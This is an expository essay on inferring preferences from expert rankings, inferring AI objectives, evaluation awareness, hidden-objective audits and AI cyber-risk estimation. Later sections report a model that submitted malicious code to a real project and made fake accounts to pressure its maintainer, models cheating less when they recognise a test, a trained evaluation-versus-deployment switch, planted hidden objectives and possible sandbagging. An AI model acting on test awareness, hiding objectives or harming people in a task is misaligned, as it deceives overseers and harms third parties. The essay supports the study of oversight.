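Suppose a judge ranks threats to a coastline by a weighted sum of area affected and recovery time, each scored from 0 to 1, with weight w on area and 1 − w on recovery time. Threat X scores 1 for area and 0 for recovery time, and threat Y scores 0 and 0.5. If the judge ranks X as worse than Y, then w > 0.5(1 − w), so w is above one third. If the judge also ranks a threat with scores of 0 and 1 as worse than X, then w is below one half. More cases would narrow the range further. Even a judge who never makes mistakes can therefore reveal how much an attribute matters,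 much as the emergency doctor did by treating some patients and not others. This works only if a weighted sum describes the judge's thinking well.

People find it hard to judge the weights directly. Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, point out that the right weight depends on the units. If an analyst measures a disease's speed of spread in weeks instead of days, the weight on speed has to change. Their experts therefore ranked whole cases, and the analysts inferred the weights from the rankings.

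### Four panels of experts

Kurowicka and colleagues studied zoonoses, diseases that pass from animals to humans. They made up 30 diseases by combining attribute levels at random, to avoid bias in the choice of cases. Neslo's thesis covers three more panels, including the health-state panel that Neslo and Cooke had described.

| Subject | Experts | Cases | Attributes | What each expert ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
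| Threats to coastal ecosystems | 64 | 30 | 5 | The five greatest and five smallest threats |
| Emerging zoonoses | 11 | 30 | 9 | Six overlapping groups of seven |
| Health states | 19 | 17 | 6 | Five overlapping groups of five |
| Foods made with nanotechnology | 21 | 26 | 10 | The five safest and five riskiest foods |

When groups overlap, some pairs appear twice, so we can check whether experts contradict themselves. In the health study, 13 of the 19 experts ranked all four repeated pairs the same way both times. An expert ranking at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing that. The zoonosis experts were less consistent, with only one of the 11 ranking every repeated pair the same way and another reversing them all. Kurowicka and colleagues dropped the group of least severe diseases because they couldn't rule out that its rankings were random.

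The coastal study had a different check. For 23 of the 30 threats, some other threat scored at least as high on all five attributes. An expert who judged threats only by those attributes, counting higher scores as worse, could not rank any of the 23 first. Yet those threats received 22 percent of the first places. Random choice would have given them about 77 percent, so the experts mostly followed the attributes but also considered other things.

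### Whether the weighted sum fits

A poor fit can mean either that the rankings contradict one another or that the attributes do not explain them. To separate these possibilities in the health study, Neslo first fitted a utility to each health state without using the attributes. For the 13 consistent experts, these utilities reproduced the ranking frequencies with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Neslo then fitted the weighted sum, and R² fell to 0.964. The rankings were therefore compatible with one another, and the small loss of fit came from the weighted sum.

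The zoonosis model fitted well when Kurowicka and colleagues treated each group separately. In the group they describe in detail, the fitted and observed frequencies differed by around one percentage point. But when they fitted one set of weights to five groups together, some frequencies differed by about 20 points. The separate fits also produced quite different weights, which suggests that experts may judge severe and mild diseases differently.

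The food experts showed a similar pattern. Solubility had a weight of about 5 percent in the rankings of the safest foods and about 10 percent in the rankings of the riskiest. An analyst who learned the weights from safe foods and used them to screen dangerous ones would give solubility about half the weight that the experts gave it for dangerous foods.

### Predicting rankings that the model has not seen

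For the coastal threats, Neslo fitted the weights to the first four places in the experts' rankings and used them to predict the fifth. The model predicted that 23 percent of experts would put trampling and similar human impact in fifth place, and 17 percent did. It predicted 10 percent for invasive species, and the actual figure was 12 percent. But it predicted 23 percent for shipwrecks, which only 3 percent put there, and 0 percent for a kind of nutrient pollution that 8 percent put there. Neslo considers the predictions reasonable overall, but the error for shipwrecks would matter to anyone deciding which threat to tackle next.

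Kurowicka and colleagues tested how few of the experts' answers they needed. For one group of seven diseases, they kept only the ten of 35 ranking frequencies that at least three experts had agreed on. The model still ranked the same two diseases as most severe and the same two as least severe, but it reversed the order within each pair.

In the health study, Neslo fitted the weights to the positions that at least five of the 13 experts had agreed on, and the predictions for the less popular positions were widely scattered. Averages of those predictions came closer to the experts' answers, but a user who wants to know about one health state can't rely on an average. Fitting to the less popular positions and predicting the popular ones worked better.

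The food study is the only one of the four that Neslo tested on new experts and new cases. At a workshop in 2010, three groups of experts invented their own foods, and Neslo compared their intended order with the model's. The best version of the model placed 9 of the 12 foods correctly, compared with 6 for a model that gave every attribute the same weight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only 12 foods and 9 was the best result from several versions. The model sometimes marked safe foods as unsafe but not the reverse, so its errors were at least on the cautious side.

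### Ranking on behalf of an adversary

An analyst can infer one group's values from rankings made by other people. In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013), Chen Wang and Vicki Bier asked how a government could estimate what a terrorist group values. Security experts rank possible targets by how attractive each would be to the attacker. The analyst then uses either probabilistic inversion or a Bayesian method to infer the weights the attacker gives to attributes such as deaths, property damage and symbolic importance.

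The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about a single adversary, including the experts' disagreement, whereas the one in the coastal study described how experts differed in what they thought important. If all the experts share a mistaken view of the adversary, the distribution will be narrow and wrong.

The attacker may also care about something that nobody has thought of. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, represents this with an "unobserved attribute". Adding it also guarantees that the inversion has a solution, because the analyst has not fixed the targets' scores on this attribute, so they can take whatever values fit the rankings. A large weight on it suggests that the named attributes do not explain the rankings well. But a new target has no known score on the unobserved attribute, so the experts' rankings of other targets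 reveal less about the new target.

Researchers have given less attention to which algorithm to use and how many experts to ask. *Some properties of probability inversion algorithms to elicit expert opinion* (Lark, 2015) considers two algorithms, iterative proportional fitting and PURE, while varying the size of the panel, the quality and consistency of its members, and whether the chosen attributes predicted utility. The published abstract gives no figures, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing between the algorithms.

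### Inversion and reward learning compared

| | Inversion of rankings | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | A distribution over the judges' utility functions | Usually a single reward function |
| What the analyst assumes about the judge | Each judge ranks by their own utilities, without errors | The judge or agent follows a known rule, often with random errors |
| What happens to questions the data leave open | The background distribution answers them | The compatible set stays large, or the algorithm picks one reward from it |
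| How misfit shows | The algorithm does not settle, or the fitted frequencies differ from the real ones | The predicted choices or behaviour differ from the real ones |
| Sequential behaviour | Not in these studies | Yes, through returns and policies |
| New cases | Any case whose attribute scores are known, if the weights still apply | Any case the reward model can score, but the reward may fail in a new environment |

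Reward learning could borrow Neslo's two-step check. Before blaming noisy judges, a developer could test whether any distribution over rankings reproduces their votes. If one does, the apparent noise may be disagreement, which a single reward function would hide. If such a distribution exists but the reward model still predicts the votes badly, the developer should examine the model before asking for more data.

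Analysts who use inversion could borrow a test from Skalse and colleagues, who check whether every answer compatible with the data would lead to the same decision in a planned use. For the first panel's votes on A, B and C, the analyst would then report that 40 to 60 percent rank the options in that order, not only the 43.5 percent that the algorithm returns. The methods for choosing informative environments also have an obvious counterpart in choosing which cases to show a panel. Neslo notes that no general theory yet connects the question format to the model the analyst wants to fit.

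Inversion could also handle sequential behaviour. Suppose judges rank whole courses of behaviour by a cleaning robot, and the attributes are discounted totals, such as time on the floor and number of trips. The return is then a weighted sum of those totals, so the same algorithms apply. Results from reward learning would show which weights have no effect on the rankings. If potential shaping creates an attribute with the same total for every course that starts at the dock, no ranking of those courses depends on its weight. An analyst whose background treats the weights as independent would end with the same distribution for that weight as they started with, however many judges took part. That weight could still determine how the robot behaves under a different discount factor.

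The panels that Neslo, Kurowicka and Wang describe judged ecosystems, diseases, health, food and terrorist targets, not the objectives of AI systems. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024) presents a related method that aims to recover an expert's beliefs as a full probability density, and mentions such densities as an alternative to reward models. But it deals with one expert, whereas inversion looks for a distribution over many judges' utilities. Chidambaram and colleagues' work on three-way choices is closer to inversion in this respect because they try to recover how weights vary across users, though they assume a particular rule for each user's errors.

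To try inversion on a language model, a developer would need many judges to rank the same answers, because inversion works from frequencies. Preference datasets rarely include such rankings. The developer would also have to score each answer on a few attributes, such as accuracy, length and tone, before the weights could apply to answers that nobody had ranked. A pilot could have a few dozen judges rank overlapping groups of five answers, as in the health study, and then test the weights on new judges and new answers.

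## Inferring what an AI system is pursuing

An overseer may also want to know what an AI system is pursuing. The system's objective is then the target, and its visible behaviour is the proxy.

Researchers usually test methods for inferring a model's objective on language models they have trained with a reward they chose, so that they can compare the inferred reward with the real one. But a model may not pursue the reward it was trained with. A chatbot rewarded for avoiding insults may have learned only to avoid certain words. The two objectives produce the same behaviour until an insult comes up that uses none of those words.

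### Recovering a training reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then tried to infer that reward by inverse reinforcement learning. Their algorithm treats non-toxic text as written by an expert and toxic text as written by someone less skilled. It scores each text by a weighted sum of the numbers that represent it inside the model, and adjusts the weights until the non-toxic texts score higher by a clear margin.

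On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred reward classified 84.2 percent correctly for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger one. This was slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the true reward. The algorithm had learned to recognise toxicity, but it had not recovered the exact reward, since a perfect copy would have repeated the classifier's mistakes. The researchers selected the training sentences by toxicity, whereas an auditor who did not know what a model was pursuing would first have to guess which texts to compare.

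The algorithm produced a different reward after each of 60 passes through the training process. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but scored them very differently. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task. An auditor who wants to know what this particular model is pursuing can't choose a reward that way.

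Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards. They applied the method to seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took one continuation from the model before reward training and one from the model after it. They treated the trained model as a Bradley-Terry judge that prefers its own continuation in each pair and values each text by a weighted sum of the text's features. They started with a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight and updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs of continuations.

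For toxicity, the inferred reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75.2 percent of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3 percent with the 8-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 percent.

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible rewards shrinks. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this value was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy hardly changed (76.0 and 75.2 percent). Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how many rewards remain plausible.

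The drop is less dramatic than it looks because the measure adds up over all the weights. If the reward uses all 2,048 numbers in that model's internal representation, each weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16 percent on average. In exact Bayesian calculations, five rounds give the same result as one round with all the data, so the improvement must come from extra data or from the researchers' approximation.

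That approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent, which can hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for. Suppose the less toxic continuations are always shorter to the same degree, so the pairs determine only the sum of the weights on toxicity and length. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, unlimited data can reduce it only to about 0.71, because a higher weight on one feature can always make up for a lower weight on the other. Under the approximation, the standard deviations would fall towards zero, even though the model might be pursuing only brevity.

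Bou and colleagues also trained the original model on the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing incoherent fragments. With rewards from later rounds, it produced fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the determinant, though different rewards could pass the same test.

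An auditor who has both versions of a model can, in principle, calculate the reward directly. Training of this kind usually maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty (the KL divergence) for departing from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and π is the one that maximises this, then for every answer o to a prompt p,

R(o) = β log( π(o|p) / π₀(o|p) ) + a constant for that prompt.

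This is a one-step version of the formula that Cao and colleagues derived for noisy agents. With β = 0.1, an answer that training made five times as likely has a reward 0.16 higher than an answer to the same prompt whose probability did not change. Real training does not reach the maximum, so the formula gives the reward for which the finished model would be optimal, and this may differ from the reward its developers used.

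### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated this for many pairs. They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5 and the means differ by 1, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean utility 84 percent of the time. Larger language models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Some of those utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less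 than lives in Pakistan.

Critics doubt that such answers reflect stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that trivial changes to a question's format can change the cultural preferences language models express. Mazeika and colleagues had guarded against one such effect by asking each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They could also reply that random answers would not become more consistent as models grow.

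The sizes of the utilities are harder to defend than their order. As with human judges, when one option is almost always chosen over another, the fit gives them very different values, even if the preference is slight. A ratio between the values of two lives could therefore come mostly from the assumed form of the errors. Even a model that answers with perfect consistency might act differently when given a task, so the natural test is whether the fitted utilities predict its choices as an agent.

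### Predicting choices in a new setting

Knowing a system's objective would not always be enough to predict its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the system pursues its objective optimally and that the observer knows this objective but not the system's world model, its picture of what causes what.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to help as many patients as possible. During training, 40 percent of patients had a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

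The AI may expect treatment 1 to do worse than treatment 0, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious choice. The other 60 percent of the training patients had a different blood pressure, and nobody has seen how people like them respond once a drug changes it. The AI might expect treatment 1 to work for all of them or for none, so its expected success rate lies between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Treatment 1's expected advantage could therefore be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

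Because this range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the training data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent.

With the same success rates, the observer could predict the choice if more than two thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure. If 80 percent had had it, treatment 1 would work for at least 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 60 percent.

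The table shows how the result depends on the observer's assumptions. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the lowest possible advantage of the other is above zero.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the training patients are correct | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Those beliefs are off by at most 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
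| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90 percent of the time when the real outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something unknown has changed, and 90 percent of patients now have that blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something unknown has changed, with no further information | −1 | −1 |

An advantage can never be below −1, so in the last case the observer has learned nothing from watching the AI.

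Other assumptions narrow the range. If blood pressure were unrelated to anything else that affects recovery, and the AI knew this, the 40 percent would be representative of everyone. The AI would expect treatment 1 to work for all the new patients and treatment 0 for half, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, in which a third variable accounts for the connection, also narrows the range. Observing the AI in additional environments can narrow it too, provided that the AI's beliefs are accurate in all of them. For example, if the new setting fixes both blood pressure and heart rate, observing the AI in a setting where a drug fixed only one of them helps.

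### When a system can recognise a test

A system's behaviour is harder to predict if it depends on whether someone is testing it. A medical AI with an unfamiliar group of patients does not pose this difficulty, because it has no reason to mislead anyone. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different objectives produce exactly the same behaviour during evaluation.

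The theorem assumes that evaluators observe only a finite set of situations, that the system can make its behaviour depend on cues associated with testing, and that at least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but to different behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators therefore cannot distinguish the two objectives by testing only in those situations, however often they repeat the tests.

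The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the result's importance depends on how likely such a pair of objectives is in practice. Santos-Grueiro first simulates two agents crossing a grid with deadly lava. One avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes risky shortcuts whenever there are few guardrails. In the tests, guardrails always surround the safe route. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent.

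Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output the label "refuse" after a message that announced an evaluation and "comply" after one that announced deployment. It gave the right label every time on new prompts, but only 15.9 percent of the time when the announcements were reworded. Two thirds of the outputs after reworded announcements contained neither label, and nearly all the rest were "refuse".

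This proves that such a switch can exist in a language model. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence against the view that training favours simpler, unconditional behaviour, since about 1,500 examples were enough to produce the switch. But those examples rewarded the switch directly, which ordinary training would not do on purpose. The switch was also easy to expose, because rewording the announcement disrupted it, whereas a system that understood what a test was would be harder to catch.

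Another result limits how far behaviour can differ. Let Z be everything the system observes and R be whether it is in a test or in real use, with both equally likely. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of behaviour between the two, then

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about R. A cue that lets the system guess correctly 60 percent of the time, when chance would give 50, has a mutual information of about 0.02, so behaviour could differ by up to 20 percentage points. If tests looked exactly like real use, it could not differ at all. Developers can therefore make tests more informative by making them more realistic, though a finite number of realistic tests may still miss rare situations.

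Evidence from inside the system could also distinguish the two systems, as reading the code would for the poker player's two programs. In the lava example, an evaluator who could see that an agent's choice depended on the number of guardrails would have found the problem without removing any. Santos-Grueiro requires that the two systems' internal states differ in at least some tested situations, and does not claim that current tools can give guarantees.

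### What a suspicion of testing shows

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The idea of a test therefore comes readily to this model, which makes Santos-Grueiro's second assumption more plausible.

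The 96 percent figure does not show that the model can distinguish tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test during real use. If that rate were also 96 percent, the suspicion would not help distinguish the two. If it were 10 percent, and behaviour depended only on the suspicion, some behaviour could be up to 86 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. A model may also respond to cues that it never mentions. The figure also doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did, or in which direction.

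Anthropic has published some evidence from its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an automated audit in which an investigator used interpretability tools to examine Mythos 5.2. The readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour.

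Evaluators can measure such an effect by changing the cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises as tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

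A model might also behave worse if it thinks a situation is artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

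The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, its actions are weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

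XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so running more models through it would not show which is right. Changing the cues that indicate a test or examining the models' internal states might help distinguish them.

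Models' written reasoning may become less useful for inferring what they are pursuing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to discover a hidden objective by planting one in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

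The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This fits Santos-Grueiro's argument that evidence beyond behaviour helps, although four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. The task was harder than the one Joselowitz and colleagues set their algorithm, because nobody told the teams what kind of objective to look for.

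*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that sent the models many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but less. This is consistent with the theorem, because the planted behaviours appear in response to some prompts, which a thorough search can find.

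Planted behaviours were also easier to discover when developers had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour than when they had trained it on examples. Training the model not to confess made discovery harder still. An auditor's success rate on planted objectives therefore applies to a new model only if objectives that arise by accident leave similar traces, and researchers have few confirmed examples of such objectives with which to check this.

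## Estimating a risk that cannot be measured

Researchers can plant an objective in a model to test whether auditors can find it, but they can't stage a wave of cyberattacks to test an estimate of how likely one is. Developers usually measure something easier, such as how many hacking exercises a model can solve, and add safeguards when the score passes a threshold. They still don't know how many criminals would use the model, how often those criminals would succeed or how much harm they would do.

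### From a benchmark task to a probability

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to get from scores to harm. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit organisation, and have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with one kind of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
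3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no help from AI.
4. For each factor, choose a benchmark whose tasks call for similar skills.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would have if a particular task were the hardest that the attackers' AI model could solve.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Risk is the product of the factors:

risk = attackers × attempts × P(success) × damage.

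In cybersecurity, the kinds of attacker, target and attack can combine in 560 ways, so the analysts model only a few common or plausible combinations. Their estimate therefore doesn't cover all cyber risk.

In step 5, "hardest" means that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks too, and usually fails at harder ones. The experts have to infer what else such a model could do. This treats ability as a single scale, but two models with the same hardest task could differ greatly in how useful they are to a criminal.

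### Two groups of experts

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had already tried step 5 in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, on a single factor: the probability that a criminal group, having tricked its way into a large company's systems, successfully develops and deploys malware there. Professional forecasters had put this at 25 percent if the group did not use AI.

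The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took on each task, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks and held a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task. The experts made their own estimates, discussed them in one of two groups and then revised them.

Of 20 invited experts, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding what was asked. The table gives the final estimates of the remaining five and of two others who left after the second task.

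| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

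For the hardest task, the five estimates were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 percent, so none was close to the mean of 58.

The question specified what the model could do, so the groups agreed about that but had different forward maps, meaning they disagreed about what followed from it. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is messy and few criminals know how to use a model well.

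Discussion probably made the views within each group more alike. One member of group A raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40 to 55 percent after hearing the others. A member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how well it represented a real network. Agreement within each group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions would be. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

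Since the factors multiply, changing one probability changes the risk in the same proportion. If nothing else changes, raising this probability from 25 percent to group B's 38 percent multiplies the risk by 1.5, and raising it to group A's average of 72 percent multiplies the risk by 2.9. If an attack had three such steps and the groups disagreed equally about each, the risk would be 3.5 times the baseline according to group B and about 24 times according to group A.

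### A whole attack

Later in 2025 the method got a full trial. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. They split the probability of success into steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) × … × P(sₙ|sₙ₋₁).

For ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers put the baseline at 6.4 percent, leaving aside whether the victim pays. Nine experts then estimated how AI would change this scenario. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a plausible range and a degree of confidence in that range. This was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had a language model play five different experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

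The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time preserves the tendency of someone who is pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about others. The model still omits some connections, such as the probable tendency of a higher chance of success to attract more attackers.

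The ranges were wide compared with the effects the researchers wanted to measure. For the first step of the ransomware attack, getting into the company's systems, the simulated experts' most likely value was 66 percent with the best AI of October 2025 and 77 percent with a model that could solve every benchmark task. The 90 percent range for the 66 percent figure ran from 18 to 93 percent.

AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two. The reductions occurred probably partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Suppose a criminal group has a 90 percent chance of making one attack a year and a 10 percent chance of making 50, which averages 5.9. An estimator who thinks AI will double the typical figure, and so answers "about 2", has cut the average by two thirds.

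Human experts also made odd choices. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They value the exercise more for showing where experts disagree, which a vague word like "significantly" would hide.

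All the estimates also assume the benchmark scores are right. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately did badly, every factor in every scenario would be too low. The methodology paper leaves this possibility out of its calculations but says it would probably outweigh any other uncertainty if included.

### What the experts are being asked to judge

The nuclear accident study asked experts only about things that someone could in principle measure. The cyber experts estimated a success rate that nobody will ever observe, but their question might seem to meet that standard, because someone could in principle give the same model to a thousand criminal groups and count how many succeed.

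The organisers have to specify the experiment, because two experts who filled in the details differently would be estimating different quantities. Experts in the pilot asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once.

A bigger difference from probabilistic inversion is that the nuclear experts predicted plume widths, from which analysts calculated the hidden parameters, whereas the cyber experts estimated the hidden parameters directly. The cyber experts did not make their forward map explicit, so nobody could check whether any distribution over the parameters fitted their views about things they could observe.

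For a true inversion, the organisers would need to ask about measurable results. An uplift study could provide these by comparing how people perform on a realistic exercise with and without a model. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such studies in advance. They also suggest comparing their estimates with data from security companies, such as the number of attacks each criminal group carries out.

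Suppose the experts expect a model to raise the success rate in a realistic exercise from 25 to 75 percent, a gain of 50 points. In real attacks, only a fraction s of this gain survives, because defenders react and criminals use the model clumsily. The real success rate is then

0.25 + 0.5s.

Group A's 72 percent corresponds to s = 0.93 and group B's 38 percent to s = 0.26. Both groups could predict the exercise perfectly and still disagree about real attacks, because the exercise's results don't depend on s. The analyst would need a second observable that depends on s, such as how often attacks succeed against monitored companies after a model of known ability becomes available. Even that would be hard to interpret, since defences and models keep changing.

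### Language models on the panel

Expert panels are slow and expensive. Many use the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise their answers. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses language models in place of the experts and the mediator who writes the summary. It gives each panelist a different professional background and tests whether the estimates can be trusted.

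Their main test uses quantities with known answers, the published success rates of many AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks (Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym). Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five to estimate it from the others. The table gives results for panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models they used.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the truth (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points | Error from guessing the average of the others |
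|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlation is partly due to differences between its three types of task, some of which are much easier than others. Within a single type, the average correlation was 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz then withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.30 within BountyBench's task types, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A panel that knew nothing about the hidden score could produce a negative correlation by guessing near the average of the remaining scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average, so the panel's guesses would be slightly low for strong agents and slightly high for weak ones.

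The panels regained most of their accuracy when they learned the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmarks made little difference. Lorenz and Fritz take this as a sign that the panels use relevant evidence, as any good estimator must. But it also suggests that their skill comes largely from knowing how well-known models compare, which is less useful for a question about an unnamed future model whose hardest task is Frog WAF. The largest errors on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than any the panel had seen. Someone estimating the risk from the next model is in the same situation.

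The panels can be right about every benchmark and wrong about crime. Someone from group A and someone from group B could predict all the hidden scores equally well, because their dispute concerns what the scores imply. A bad result on such questions would be a good reason to reject a panel. A good result shows that the panel can read the evidence and handle percentages, but favours neither group. (Seed variables, the questions with known answers that analysts use to score human experts, raise the same issue.)

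Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with three panels of human experts:

- **The malware pilot.** GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group.
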